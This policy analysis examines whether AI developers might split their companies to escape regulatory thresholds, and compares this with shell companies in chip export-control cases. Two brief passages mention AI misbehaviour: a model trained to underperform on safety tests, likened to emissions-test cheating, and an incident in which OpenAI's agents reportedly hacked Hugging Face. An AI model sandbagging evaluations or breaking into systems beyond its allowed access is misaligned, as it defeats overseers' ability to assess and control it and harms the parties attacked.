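The European Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk, so a developer that stops just short of the threshold cannot be sure of escaping designation. But a developer below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission that its model may carry systemic risk, and officials may learn what the model can do only after its release. Developers can also lobby or sue over a decision that rests on judgement. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticise the use of compute, but they warn that a test with many qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty.

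Instead of setting a compute threshold, governments can name the companies they want to supervise. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, takes this approach. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Nobody has to calculate compute, and the list can include a company such as Nvidia that matters more for its chips than for its own models. But a list favours companies that can negotiate their way onto or off it. It also goes out of date whenever a new laboratory reaches the frontier, and a voluntary agreement gives officials little power over a company that leaves.

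### OpenAI's proposed limit on prediction scores

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on shared limits based on a model's loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Loss measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after the first stage of training, and a lower loss means better prediction. It is the logarithm of perplexity. A perplexity of two means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

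Loss has one clear advantage over compute, because it falls when a developer finds a better training method, even if the number of operations stays the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes loss as one measure among several but notes that it leaves out everything a model learns after pre-training. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

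Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on loss would be easy to game. The figures include two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The difference in scores came from training done after the loss was measured.

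A company can also change the score itself, because it depends on the mix of training material and the format of the test (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026, summarising Kaplan's reply). Each company currently uses its own private data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of two companies' curves but not their heights (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). A common secret test run by an outside body would help with both problems, but not with Kaplan's further concern that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

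### Which substitutes remove the reason to divide a company

A company gains nothing by splitting into separate entities if legal duties depend on an examination of the model and fall on whoever develops or operates it. It can still gain if those duties depend on the company's identity or size.

| Substitute | Would dividing the company help? |
|---|---|
| Ability test | No, if the duties follow the model to any new owner |
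| Official designation of a model | No, on the same condition, though a split could make the model harder for officials to find |
| List of named companies | Yes, unless the list also covers their affiliates |
| Limit on prediction scores | No, if it binds every developer; yes, if it binds only companies that signed |
| Standards for every developer | No |

Ability tests can miss a risk that comes from two models owned by different companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a capable agent and a weaker model that knows about biological weapons. If each belonged to a separate company, the risk would be harder to catch, because each model might pass its own test. An evaluator would have to test them together, and might not know that the two companies had a common owner.

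Only the approach in the last row would completely remove the incentive to evade. The November recommendations in California include "baseline standards for all AI developers". If the legislature applied these regardless of size, there would be no threshold to evade, but they would burden the start-ups that thresholds were meant to protect. Exempting small companies would again give developers a reason to look small, so the exemption would need an affiliate rule like the one in SB 53.

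## Would AI developers split themselves to stay under a threshold?

A developer has reason to split itself to qualify for a small-company exemption only if the duties it would avoid cost more than the split. For today's leading companies, those duties probably cost less. The calculation is different for a developer close to a threshold, and it would change if lawmakers attached heavier duties to the same thresholds.

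### What a developer would save

The fines in California and New York are low. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, and its penalty clause names only large frontier developers (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). The first version of New York's act set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the March 2026 amendment cut both by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the reduced fines "modest".

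But a developer can commit several violations in a year. Suppose a company with just over $500 million in revenue wrongly treats itself as small and releases three frontier models that year. It fails to publish a safety framework and three full model reports, and it never sends either state the four quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. If each missing document counts as one violation, California could seek $8 million and New York $22 million. The $30 million total would be about 6% of the company's revenue, compared with 0.15% for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

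European fines can be far larger. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum is $600 million. But splitting a company achieves little in the EU, because the 10^25 threshold does not depend on revenue and the Commission counts work that others do on a provider's behalf.

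Estimates of compliance costs are poor. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 for making an AI system or model comply with the AI Act, and of up to 17% added to development costs. Both figures are for AI projects in general. For a training run that costs $139 million, 17% would be about $24 million, roughly fifty times the €400,000 figure. The true cost for a frontier developer is probably between the two, because outside testing and tight security cost more than €400,000 but don't rise in proportion to the cost of compute.

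The leading companies already do much of what SB 53 requires. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while stricter bills failed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. If one of them split itself to escape SB 53, it would avoid only the requirements that go beyond what it already does voluntarily.

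Large developers also face a legal risk, because the law makes their promises enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company had not put them in place, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A developer below the revenue threshold can publish a framework and depart from it without risking this fine.

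New York will also charge large developers for supervising them. The New York State Senate text divides the new office's expenses among them in "pro rata shares". If the office spent $10 million a year and five developers split the cost equally, each would pay $2 million. If one dropped off the list, the other four would each pay $2.5 million, so they would have a reason to report a rival that had made itself look small.

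### What a division would cost

Because of the affiliate rule, an owner who wants to get below the revenue threshold must either give up control of part of the business or unlawfully conceal that control.

Giving up control of part of a business is expensive. Suppose a developer earns $600 million a year and employs 20 specialists, at $500,000 each, to meet the duties of a large developer. To get down to the $500 million threshold, it would have to give up a business with $100 million in yearly sales to save $10 million a year. Growth would also soon undo the benefit. If the developer split into equal halves and each grew by 50% a year, both would pass $500 million in about 15 months.

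Each half would need its own lawyers, accountants, security team and computing contracts. The halves would also have to stop freely sharing model weights, training data and research results, since close cooperation could lead New York to treat them as a group acting in concert. For companies that compete over a lead of a few months, losing that exchange may be worse than paying duplicate salaries. Investors would want to know which half owned the valuable model and which was liable for the debts.

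Investors might limit their control of a laboratory to keep it under the revenue threshold. The law firm Steptoe reads the affiliates in SB 53 as "potentially including major investors". A company with $3 billion in revenue that was about to take control of a small laboratory might therefore settle for a smaller stake or fewer board seats, so that its revenue would not be counted with the laboratory's. This seems the most likely way for the revenue threshold to affect how companies are organised, because nobody has to divide a business or set up a shell company, and a regulator would struggle to tell the arrangement from an ordinary negotiation over shares.

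Splitting a company to stay under the compute threshold would cost much less. California's law does not expressly add affiliates' computing operations together, so an owner could keep control of two companies that each did part of the training, and pay for little more than some legal work. A group with less than $500 million in revenue would gain almost nothing, because it would escape only the basic duties. The incentive is strongest for a group with more revenue than that which has not yet trained a model above 10^26 operations, because its first such model would bring all the duties of a large developer at once.

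Low fines reduce a developer's incentive to split itself up as well as its incentive to comply. A company willing to disregard the law could choose not to file and risk a $1 million fine, which might be less than its lawyers would charge for the restructuring.

### Conduct between avoidance and evasion

Yew and her co-authors examine what they call "avoision", conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They divide it into three tiers, according to how much of the AI Act a company is trying to escape:

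- **Scope.** The company arranges its product so that the Act does not apply at all, for example by placing a human decision-maker outside the EU between the AI's output and European users.
- **Exemptions.** The company claims an exception that lawmakers wrote for others, such as those for scientific research and open-source models.
- **Categories.** The company accepts that the Act applies but aims for a class with lighter duties. Staying below 10^25 FLOP through small models, distillation or training spread over many devices belongs here.

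The scheme also applies to the American laws. A split that keeps every company below 10^26 operations aims to escape the laws' scope, while one that keeps revenue below $500 million only moves the developer into a lighter category. A company might also try to use the exemption in New York's act for accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. A commercial training run with a university partner would test how far that exemption reaches.

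Yew and colleagues included a tactic only if it complied with the wording of the AI Act, went against its intent and made economic sense. They looked for a current example of each tactic or, more often, a precedent from another field. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers altered seeds with radiation and chemicals instead. This gave them similar crops that the rules did not cover. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that American regulators would class it as a light truck, which faced looser environmental rules.

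These precedents show that a tactic is possible, but not how common it is. The researchers picked cases in which someone gamed a rule, and did not count the companies that faced a similar rule and obeyed it. Some of their comparisons weaken the paper's argument. Several defendants in American patent cases claimed an exemption for experimental use while pursuing revenue, and lost. The paper also likens a model trained to underperform on safety tests to the software that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests. That software was illegal, which suggests that such a model would not meet the paper's own requirement of lawful conduct.

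They acknowledge that there was "little documentation" of avoision under the AI Act when they wrote, because the law was new and companies were still working out their response. None of the tactics they describe involves dividing a company. The closest is shifting duties between firms that are already separate, as when Microsoft argued under EU privacy law that a school, not Microsoft, had to tell students about their data.

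### How firms have reacted to thresholds in other fields

Economists have measured how firms respond to size thresholds where there are enough firms to compare. They usually look for clustering, an unusually large number of firms just below the threshold. Clustering alone doesn't show whether the firms split, stopped growing or lied about their size, so the better studies also use other evidence.

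The best-known evidence of splitting comes from Japan, which introduced a value-added tax in 1989. A company with yearly sales below ¥500 million could use a simplified calculation that often lowered its tax, and the test applied to each corporation separately. Onji (2009), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, compared the sizes of Japanese corporations before and after the tax began and found that they clustered just below the threshold afterwards. Onji attributes this to larger firms separately incorporating parts of their business so that each part qualified. Some of the firms may have held back sales or under-reported them instead. But one would expect splitting under a rule that ignores common ownership, as the compute thresholds in California and the FRONTIER Act appear to do.

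American companies have stayed small without splitting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to have their internal financial controls assessed and audited, but regulators postponed the requirement for companies whose shares held by outsiders were worth less than $75 million. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that companies with a reason to stay below that threshold invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, which tend to lower a company's share price and therefore its measured size.

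An AI developer could do the equivalent by ending a training run early or delaying a product launch until January, and an affiliate rule would not prevent either. The reduction in outside shareholdings is closer to a change of structure, because it changed who held the shares without changing what the business did.

A special unit of Spain's tax authority closely monitors companies that report more than €6 million in yearly revenue. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that reported revenues clustered just below this amount, especially in industries whose sales leave a long paper trail. The difference between industries suggests that companies were hiding sales, because the unit has more staff to check a company's return against its customers' records. The paper trail should have made little difference if companies had merely disliked growing. AI developers leave a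 similar trail in their bills for computing power, so a developer with something to hide would have a strong reason to avoid scrutiny by an office that could request those bills.

A reporting threshold can affect what companies do below it even when nobody disguises anything. In 2001 the United States raised the value at which companies generally had to notify officials of a merger in advance from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) compared the newly exempt mergers with those that companies still had to report. Investigations of the exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors became more common among them. Merger law has a separate rule against dividing a deal to avoid notification, but these companies could make deals that officials were unlikely to hear about without dividing them. A developer whose model really does fall below 10^26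 operations might likewise take risks that it would avoid if it had to publish a report.

### Do these findings apply to AI developers?

The Japanese and Spanish tax authorities had to watch many thousands of firms, most of them unknown to the public. SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, according to Brookings. Journalists follow these companies daily, their investors examine their structure, and hundreds of their employees would know if a training run moved to a sister company halfway through. SB 53 protects employees who report certain risks or violations, though New York's act does not. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) also requires the state's attorney general to publish a yearly summary of such reports from January 2027. These summaries could provide some of the first official evidence about what happens inside these companies.

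Eight firms are too few for researchers to detect clustering just below a threshold. If two of them trained models with 9 × 10^25 operations, the reason could be evasion, cost savings or coincidence, and no statistical test could determine which. Evidence of evasion by AI developers will have to come from documents and witnesses.

Public commitments are a weaker safeguard than they look. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later, but only twelve had published one by the end of 2025, by METR's count. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but says the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack independent audits or clear decision-making authority. The timing suggests that the law prompted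 some of the improvement, so a company might let its framework lapse if it no longer had to comply.

More developers may also come close to the threshold. According to a projection on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, around 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 will by the start of 2030. A few companies could train most of these, and the projection may be too high, since Anthropic says most of its 2026 models stayed below the threshold. Still, a newcomer with one large model, little public reputation and no safety staff would save far more by avoiding the law than OpenAI or Google would, and outsiders would find its ownership hard to trace.

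Developers based abroad have different incentives. A company with no staff or assets in the United States may doubt that a state attorney general could collect a fine, and so have no reason to reorganise. One that wants American customers might sell through a separate local company that had trained no models. The foreign developer would still have duties in New York, but officials would first have to identify it. Companies that smuggle AI chips have used shell companies to hide this sort of information from American officials.

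### Disputes over coverage in 2026

No developer has publicly argued in 2026 that its corporate structure puts it outside SB 53. Whether the law covered OpenAI was not the central issue in The Midas Project's complaint. The closest thing to a dispute over coverage came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and it concerned the incident and the model rather than corporate ownership.

OpenAI's reaction to the hack also seems inconsistent with a leading developer trying to evade the law. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A less generous explanation is that a company certain to be covered may gain from rules that also bind its smaller rivals.

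Outsiders have disagreed about whether any model has reached the 10^26 threshold. Brookings states that no current model has, and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. The second claim is wrong, because Llama 3.1 had already used almost two fifths of that amount in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside analysts' estimates that a few models had exceeded the threshold. If policy researchers can differ this much, a developer slightly above the threshold could claim to be below it without attracting much notice.

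*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists which companies California's law should cover among the choices the state must still make in implementing it. A similar dispute has arisen over a draft federal bill. In October, the technology investor David Sacks objected to the bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, because its 10^25 threshold would eventually cover much smaller start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). If he is right, the bill would apply to many companies that now have no reason to think about thresholds.

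Heavier duties would give developers more reason to split themselves than a lower threshold would. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a California bill, introduced in December 2026, that would limit the share of computing a "very large frontier developer" could devote to frontier AI research and development. The limit would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on such work in the past 12 months and had trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The bill would also make these developers wait before using a new model to automate their own research.

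A developer that spent $1.2 billion could then gain a great deal by splitting into two companies that spent $600 million each. The gain would exceed the salaries of 20 compliance specialists, because both halves could keep using as much of their computing for research as they liked while their larger rivals could not. Whether such a law counted affiliates' spending together would matter much more than it does under SB 53.

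## Can regulators see through shell companies? Evidence from chip export controls

An owner who secretly splits a laboratory to escape a threshold is relying on officials not to trace the pieces back to one controller. No AI safety regulator is known to have faced this problem, but American export officials regularly face a similar one. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese buyer that expects to be refused a licence has a reason to put another company's name on the order. The resulting prosecutions and investigations are the closest real evidence of how well officials can identify the party behind a company.

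### Buying chips through other companies

Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, used his Houston shell company, Hao Global, to buy thousands of Nvidia chips from the computer maker Lenovo, according to The Wire China. Investigators allege that the scheme began in October 2024 and lasted eight months. The Justice Department valued the smuggled H100 and H200 chips at at least $160 million, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

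Hsu had already pleaded guilty when the department announced the case that December. The department had also detained two other men and accused them of helping to run the network, though the accusations were unproven at that point. Prosecutors said that warehouses in the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictional brand, "Sandkyan", before shipping the chips (Bloomberg Tax's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025)).

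Even if Lenovo had known who owned Hao Global, it might still not have known where the chips were going, because the scheme hid the customer rather than the owner. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the proposals for cloud companies to check their customers, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore. He said that these chips had instead passed through the United States, and asked how many more such schemes there were.

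A much larger case involves servers made by the American company Super Micro. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Ting-Wei Sun admitted his part in a $2.5 billion scheme to divert servers containing Nvidia chips. Sun was an outside consultant to the company, and his plea became public when a court unsealed documents (MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges against him.

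The difference in value between the two cases matters for AI thresholds. At an illustrative price of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $160 million would buy 4,000 chips and $2.5 billion would buy 62,500. If these were H100s running at 40% efficiency, the smaller group would need nearly two years to perform 10^26 operations, and the larger group about 46 days. This suggests that one scheme could supply enough hardware for a frontier model.

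On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) describes a three-count indictment over servers he allegedly sent to China.

In a smaller case in November 2025, prosecutors also charged four men with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand (Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). The group allegedly shipped 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and tried to ship 50 H200s and ten supercomputers. Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China* puts the total value at about $3.89 million. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the alleged front as a Tampa company called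 Janford Realtor. A supplier that asked why an estate agent needed AI chips might have stopped the sale without knowing who owned the company.

Faisal finds the same pattern in four federal cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. In each, a front company bought the hardware, the paperwork listed a buyer that never received it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sent it on to China. Prosecutors had charged eleven people by the end of November 2026, and two had pleaded guilty. The $974 million total is well below the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case, so it leaves out some or all of that case.

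Officials have also penalised a company for exporting through its own subsidiary. In February 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a $252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had illegally shipped $126 million of equipment to China through its Korean subsidiary. The subsidiary's ownership was known, so officials only had to establish where the equipment went. The penalty was twice the value of the goods and 252 times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53.

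### Two years to investigate Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, shows how long such inquiries can take when nobody has admitted anything. Commerce Department officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024 while monitoring the chip trade, according to a timeline in AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed the chief executive.

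In November 2026, the department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies. Supplying them with anything covered by American export rules requires a licence, which officials will refuse by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred. The listing is therefore a precaution and does not establish that Megaspeed broke the law.

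About two years passed between the first suspicion and the listing. In that time, a developer could train a frontier model, release it and replace it with a better one. Enforcing an AI threshold would take less investigation if the companies were all in one country, but if regulators still needed two years to require a safety plan, it would come too late for the model that prompted the inquiry.

In response to the listing, Malaysia is advising its data centres not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services (CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026)). Officials who act on a risk can therefore cut a company off without waiting for a conviction, but they may punish a company that has done nothing wrong.

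### Adding up the stakes of listed owners

The department had to list the seven companies by name because an Entity List restriction does not normally extend to companies that a listed company owns. The restriction would not cover an eighth company under the same owners until officials found and listed it, unless a supplier knew that the company's order was really for one of the seven.

The 50% Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, was meant to close this gap. It extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned, "individually or in aggregate", by parties on the Entity List or on a separate list of military buyers. The law firm Thompson Hine (2025) traces this test to the Treasury Department's long-standing rule for financial sanctions.

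Suppose one listed company owns 30% of a chip buyer in Singapore and another listed company owns 25%. Neither owns half, but the rule adds their stakes:

30% + 25% = 55%

The buyer therefore faces the same restrictions as its two listed owners, even if they have never cooperated and unlisted investors hold the other 45%. If the second company's stake were only 15%, the two would hold 45% in total and the rule would not apply. The rule also counts indirect ownership, as Baker McKenzie explains, so a listed company gains nothing by holding its 30% through a wholly owned shell company.

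The rule can miss a buyer that a listed company controls without owning half of it. The listed company might own 40% and have the power to choose most of the directors, or it might own no shares and control the buyer through a loan or an exclusive contract. A control test like the one in California's and New York's AI laws would cover the first arrangement and perhaps the second.

However, a percentage test is much easier to apply. A chip supplier can compare a list of shareholders with a list of banned companies, but it would struggle to judge who directs a customer's board. The law firm Fenwick notes that even the percentage test caused trouble, because the rule took effect immediately and many exporters had no ready source of ownership data. Neither test works if the shareholder list is false, for instance because a friend holds the shares for the real owner.

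Nobody knows how well the Affiliates Rule would have worked, because it was in force for only six weeks. The United States suspended it on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China (Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*). A year later, days before the rule was due to return, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)). As of December 2026, the rule will return on that date unless the bureau acts again. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the two countries' continuing truce.

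### Following the parent company's headquarters

A separate test covers advanced chips, and the suspension does not affect it. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send these chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. An exporter therefore needs a licence to supply a Chinese group's subsidiary in Malaysia, even if neither company is on a blacklist.

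Companies came to doubt whether the test still applied. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that had restated some of the earlier requirements. A year later the bureau clarified in guidance that the requirement for Chinese-owned subsidiaries had been in force all along (CM Trade Law (2026)). By then, Quartz (2026) reports, there were questions about whether Chinese AI companies had already obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without the necessary licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. If they had, the requirement did little good while exporters were unsure that it applied. California and New York run the same risk if they leave "control" undefined.

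The two tests also cover different companies. The table assumes that the Affiliates Rule is back in force and that the buyer is in Singapore.

| Chip buyer | 50% Affiliates Rule | Headquarters test |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned by a Chinese company that is on no list | Not covered | Covered |
| Owned 30% and 25% by two listed Chinese companies | Covered | Unclear, because neither owner is obviously the parent |
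| Owned 40% by a listed Chinese company that chooses the board | Not covered | Depends on whether that company counts as the parent |
| Independent, but buying for a Chinese customer | Not covered | Covered if the chips are really for the customer, which the exporter may not know |

The last row best describes the Houston case. No ownership test would have identified the final buyer, because someone else owned the intermediary.

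Sales inside the United States create a further difficulty because they are not exports. CBS News found that some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Checking the first buyer may therefore reveal little about who ends up using the chips, though the finding does not by itself show that anyone broke the law.

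### Renting chips instead of buying them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often avoid checks on who was buying chips by renting them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had taken the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing cloud computing power was not an export, because no hardware changed hands. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that export controls therefore did not stop data centres from serving customers who could not have bought the same chips.

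The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The rule now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another embargoed country. Suppliers and data centres must investigate their customers, including whether people in those countries directly or indirectly own or control them. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

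The bureau measures "significant" in total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The rule's threshold of 12 million is therefore equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100 chips

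SB 1047's duties for computing cluster operators would have started at about 100,000 H100s. At 40% efficiency, 750 of these chips would need about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The export rule thus applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model alone, so it is harder to evade by splitting up a large job.

It also adds up computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work as a single system (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). If a Chinese company rented 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total TPP would be 16 million, above the threshold. If the sites weren't linked, each would count separately at 8 million, apparently below it. The bureau could close this gap by adding up all the computing power that one corporate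 group rents.

If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese group above the threshold, it needs a licence for the new use. Data centres that already served such groups have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements could be challenged.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The exemption gives intermediaries a reason to appear American, and the Houston case suggests that an American address is weak evidence of where chips will go.

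It is too early to know how much the rule will achieve, because most of its requirements are less than three weeks old. In principle, though, it combines a test of the whole corporate group, a limit on computing power and a duty on suppliers to investigate customers. The American AI safety laws keep these elements separate or leave them out.

### Registers of beneficial owners

Suppliers and officials can apply an ownership test only if they can find out who the owners are. The United States was briefly building a national register that might have helped. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) who owned or controlled them. According to Leddy, supporters said this information would help officials uncover the abuse of shell companies.

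In March 2025, FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners, and it made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States must still report, and they do not have to name American owners (Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*). FinCEN will also delete what American owners had already filed, according to the Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), which presents the change as relief for millions of small businesses.

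A regulator checking whether two American AI companies share an owner can therefore no longer use this register. It would need bank records, a court order, or the ownership statements that New York will collect from large developers. Most American states do not collect the names of beneficial owners when someone forms a company, so a search of state records may show only an agent's name.

The register might not have prevented much chip smuggling. In the Houston case, it would have connected Hao Global to Hsu, but that connection was never the crucial secret. The register would be more useful for enforcing an AI threshold, because it could reveal that two laboratories have the same owner, provided the owner filed honestly.

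The European Union has kept its registers of companies' beneficial owners but restricted who can see them. EU law has required member states to record these owners since 2015, and a 2018 directive opened the information to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. Authorities that deal with financial crime kept their access. A 2024 directive also gave access to people with a "legitimate interest", including journalists and campaign groups that work on money laundering. Member states were given until July 2026 to put most of these access rules into national law.

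From July 2027, EU rules will generally treat anyone who owns at least 25% of a company, or controls it by other means, as a beneficial owner. The control test could cover an investor who holds a smaller stake but directs the company through a contract. The European AI Office may need separate legal authority to use the beneficial ownership registers, since lawmakers designed them to combat money laundering rather than to enforce the AI Act.

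### Disclosure along the chain of resellers

A register of company owners would still not show who ultimately uses a product that passes through several resellers. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) proposes extending ownership disclosure to everyone along that chain. The proposal concerns access to AI models rather than chip sales, but it addresses the same problem, which is that intermediaries can hide the customer.

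The think tank cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parents as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but the list did not prohibit these sales. The parents could therefore gain access lawfully, so this is avoidance rather than evasion.

The Atlantic Council bases its remedy on a study of the spyware trade between 1992 and 2024. Spyware companies repeatedly set up subsidiaries in new countries to get around restrictions elsewhere. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers after export controls limited its sales. The Atlantic Council concludes that officials who pursue one company at a time will always be behind, and that they should instead regulate the whole network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors.

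Under the proposal, each reseller and business customer would disclose its beneficial owners, so the developer at the top of the chain could learn who was at the bottom. Officials would also track company officers and controlling owners with ties to restricted companies, because the same people often reappear under a new company name. The Atlantic Council suggests expanding the Affiliates Rule as a start, although the rule was already suspended when the Council made the suggestion.

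The same approach could apply to computing power. If a cloud company rented chips to a reseller, which rented them to a laboratory, the cloud company would receive the names of both and of their owners. It could then add up the chip-hours of two laboratories that appeared unrelated but had the same owner.

Requiring every business that uses a chatbot to disclose its owners would burden an enormous number of companies, most of which pose no risk, and would give AI developers a great deal of information about who owns other firms. A threshold based on the amount of computing power rented would exempt nearly all of these companies. A front company willing to forge shipping papers would also be willing to name a false owner, but investigators could then pursue the false statement itself without tracing the goods to their destination.

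### How far the comparison goes

A company that cannot legally buy chips has a far stronger reason to hide than a developer that must publish a safety plan. Without the chips, the company may be unable to train a competitive model, whereas a large American developer that obeys SB 53 can still train and sell any model it likes. AI developers will therefore probably evade a duty to report less often than the chip cases suggest.

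Evading the AI laws is also more tempting because the penalties are weaker. The four men in the Tampa case could in theory face up to 200 years in prison, and smugglers have taken such risks anyway. A developer that breaks SB 53 risks only a modest fine. No state AI office has powers comparable to those of the export bureau, which has its own investigators and can cut a company off from American technology before anyone has proved a crime.

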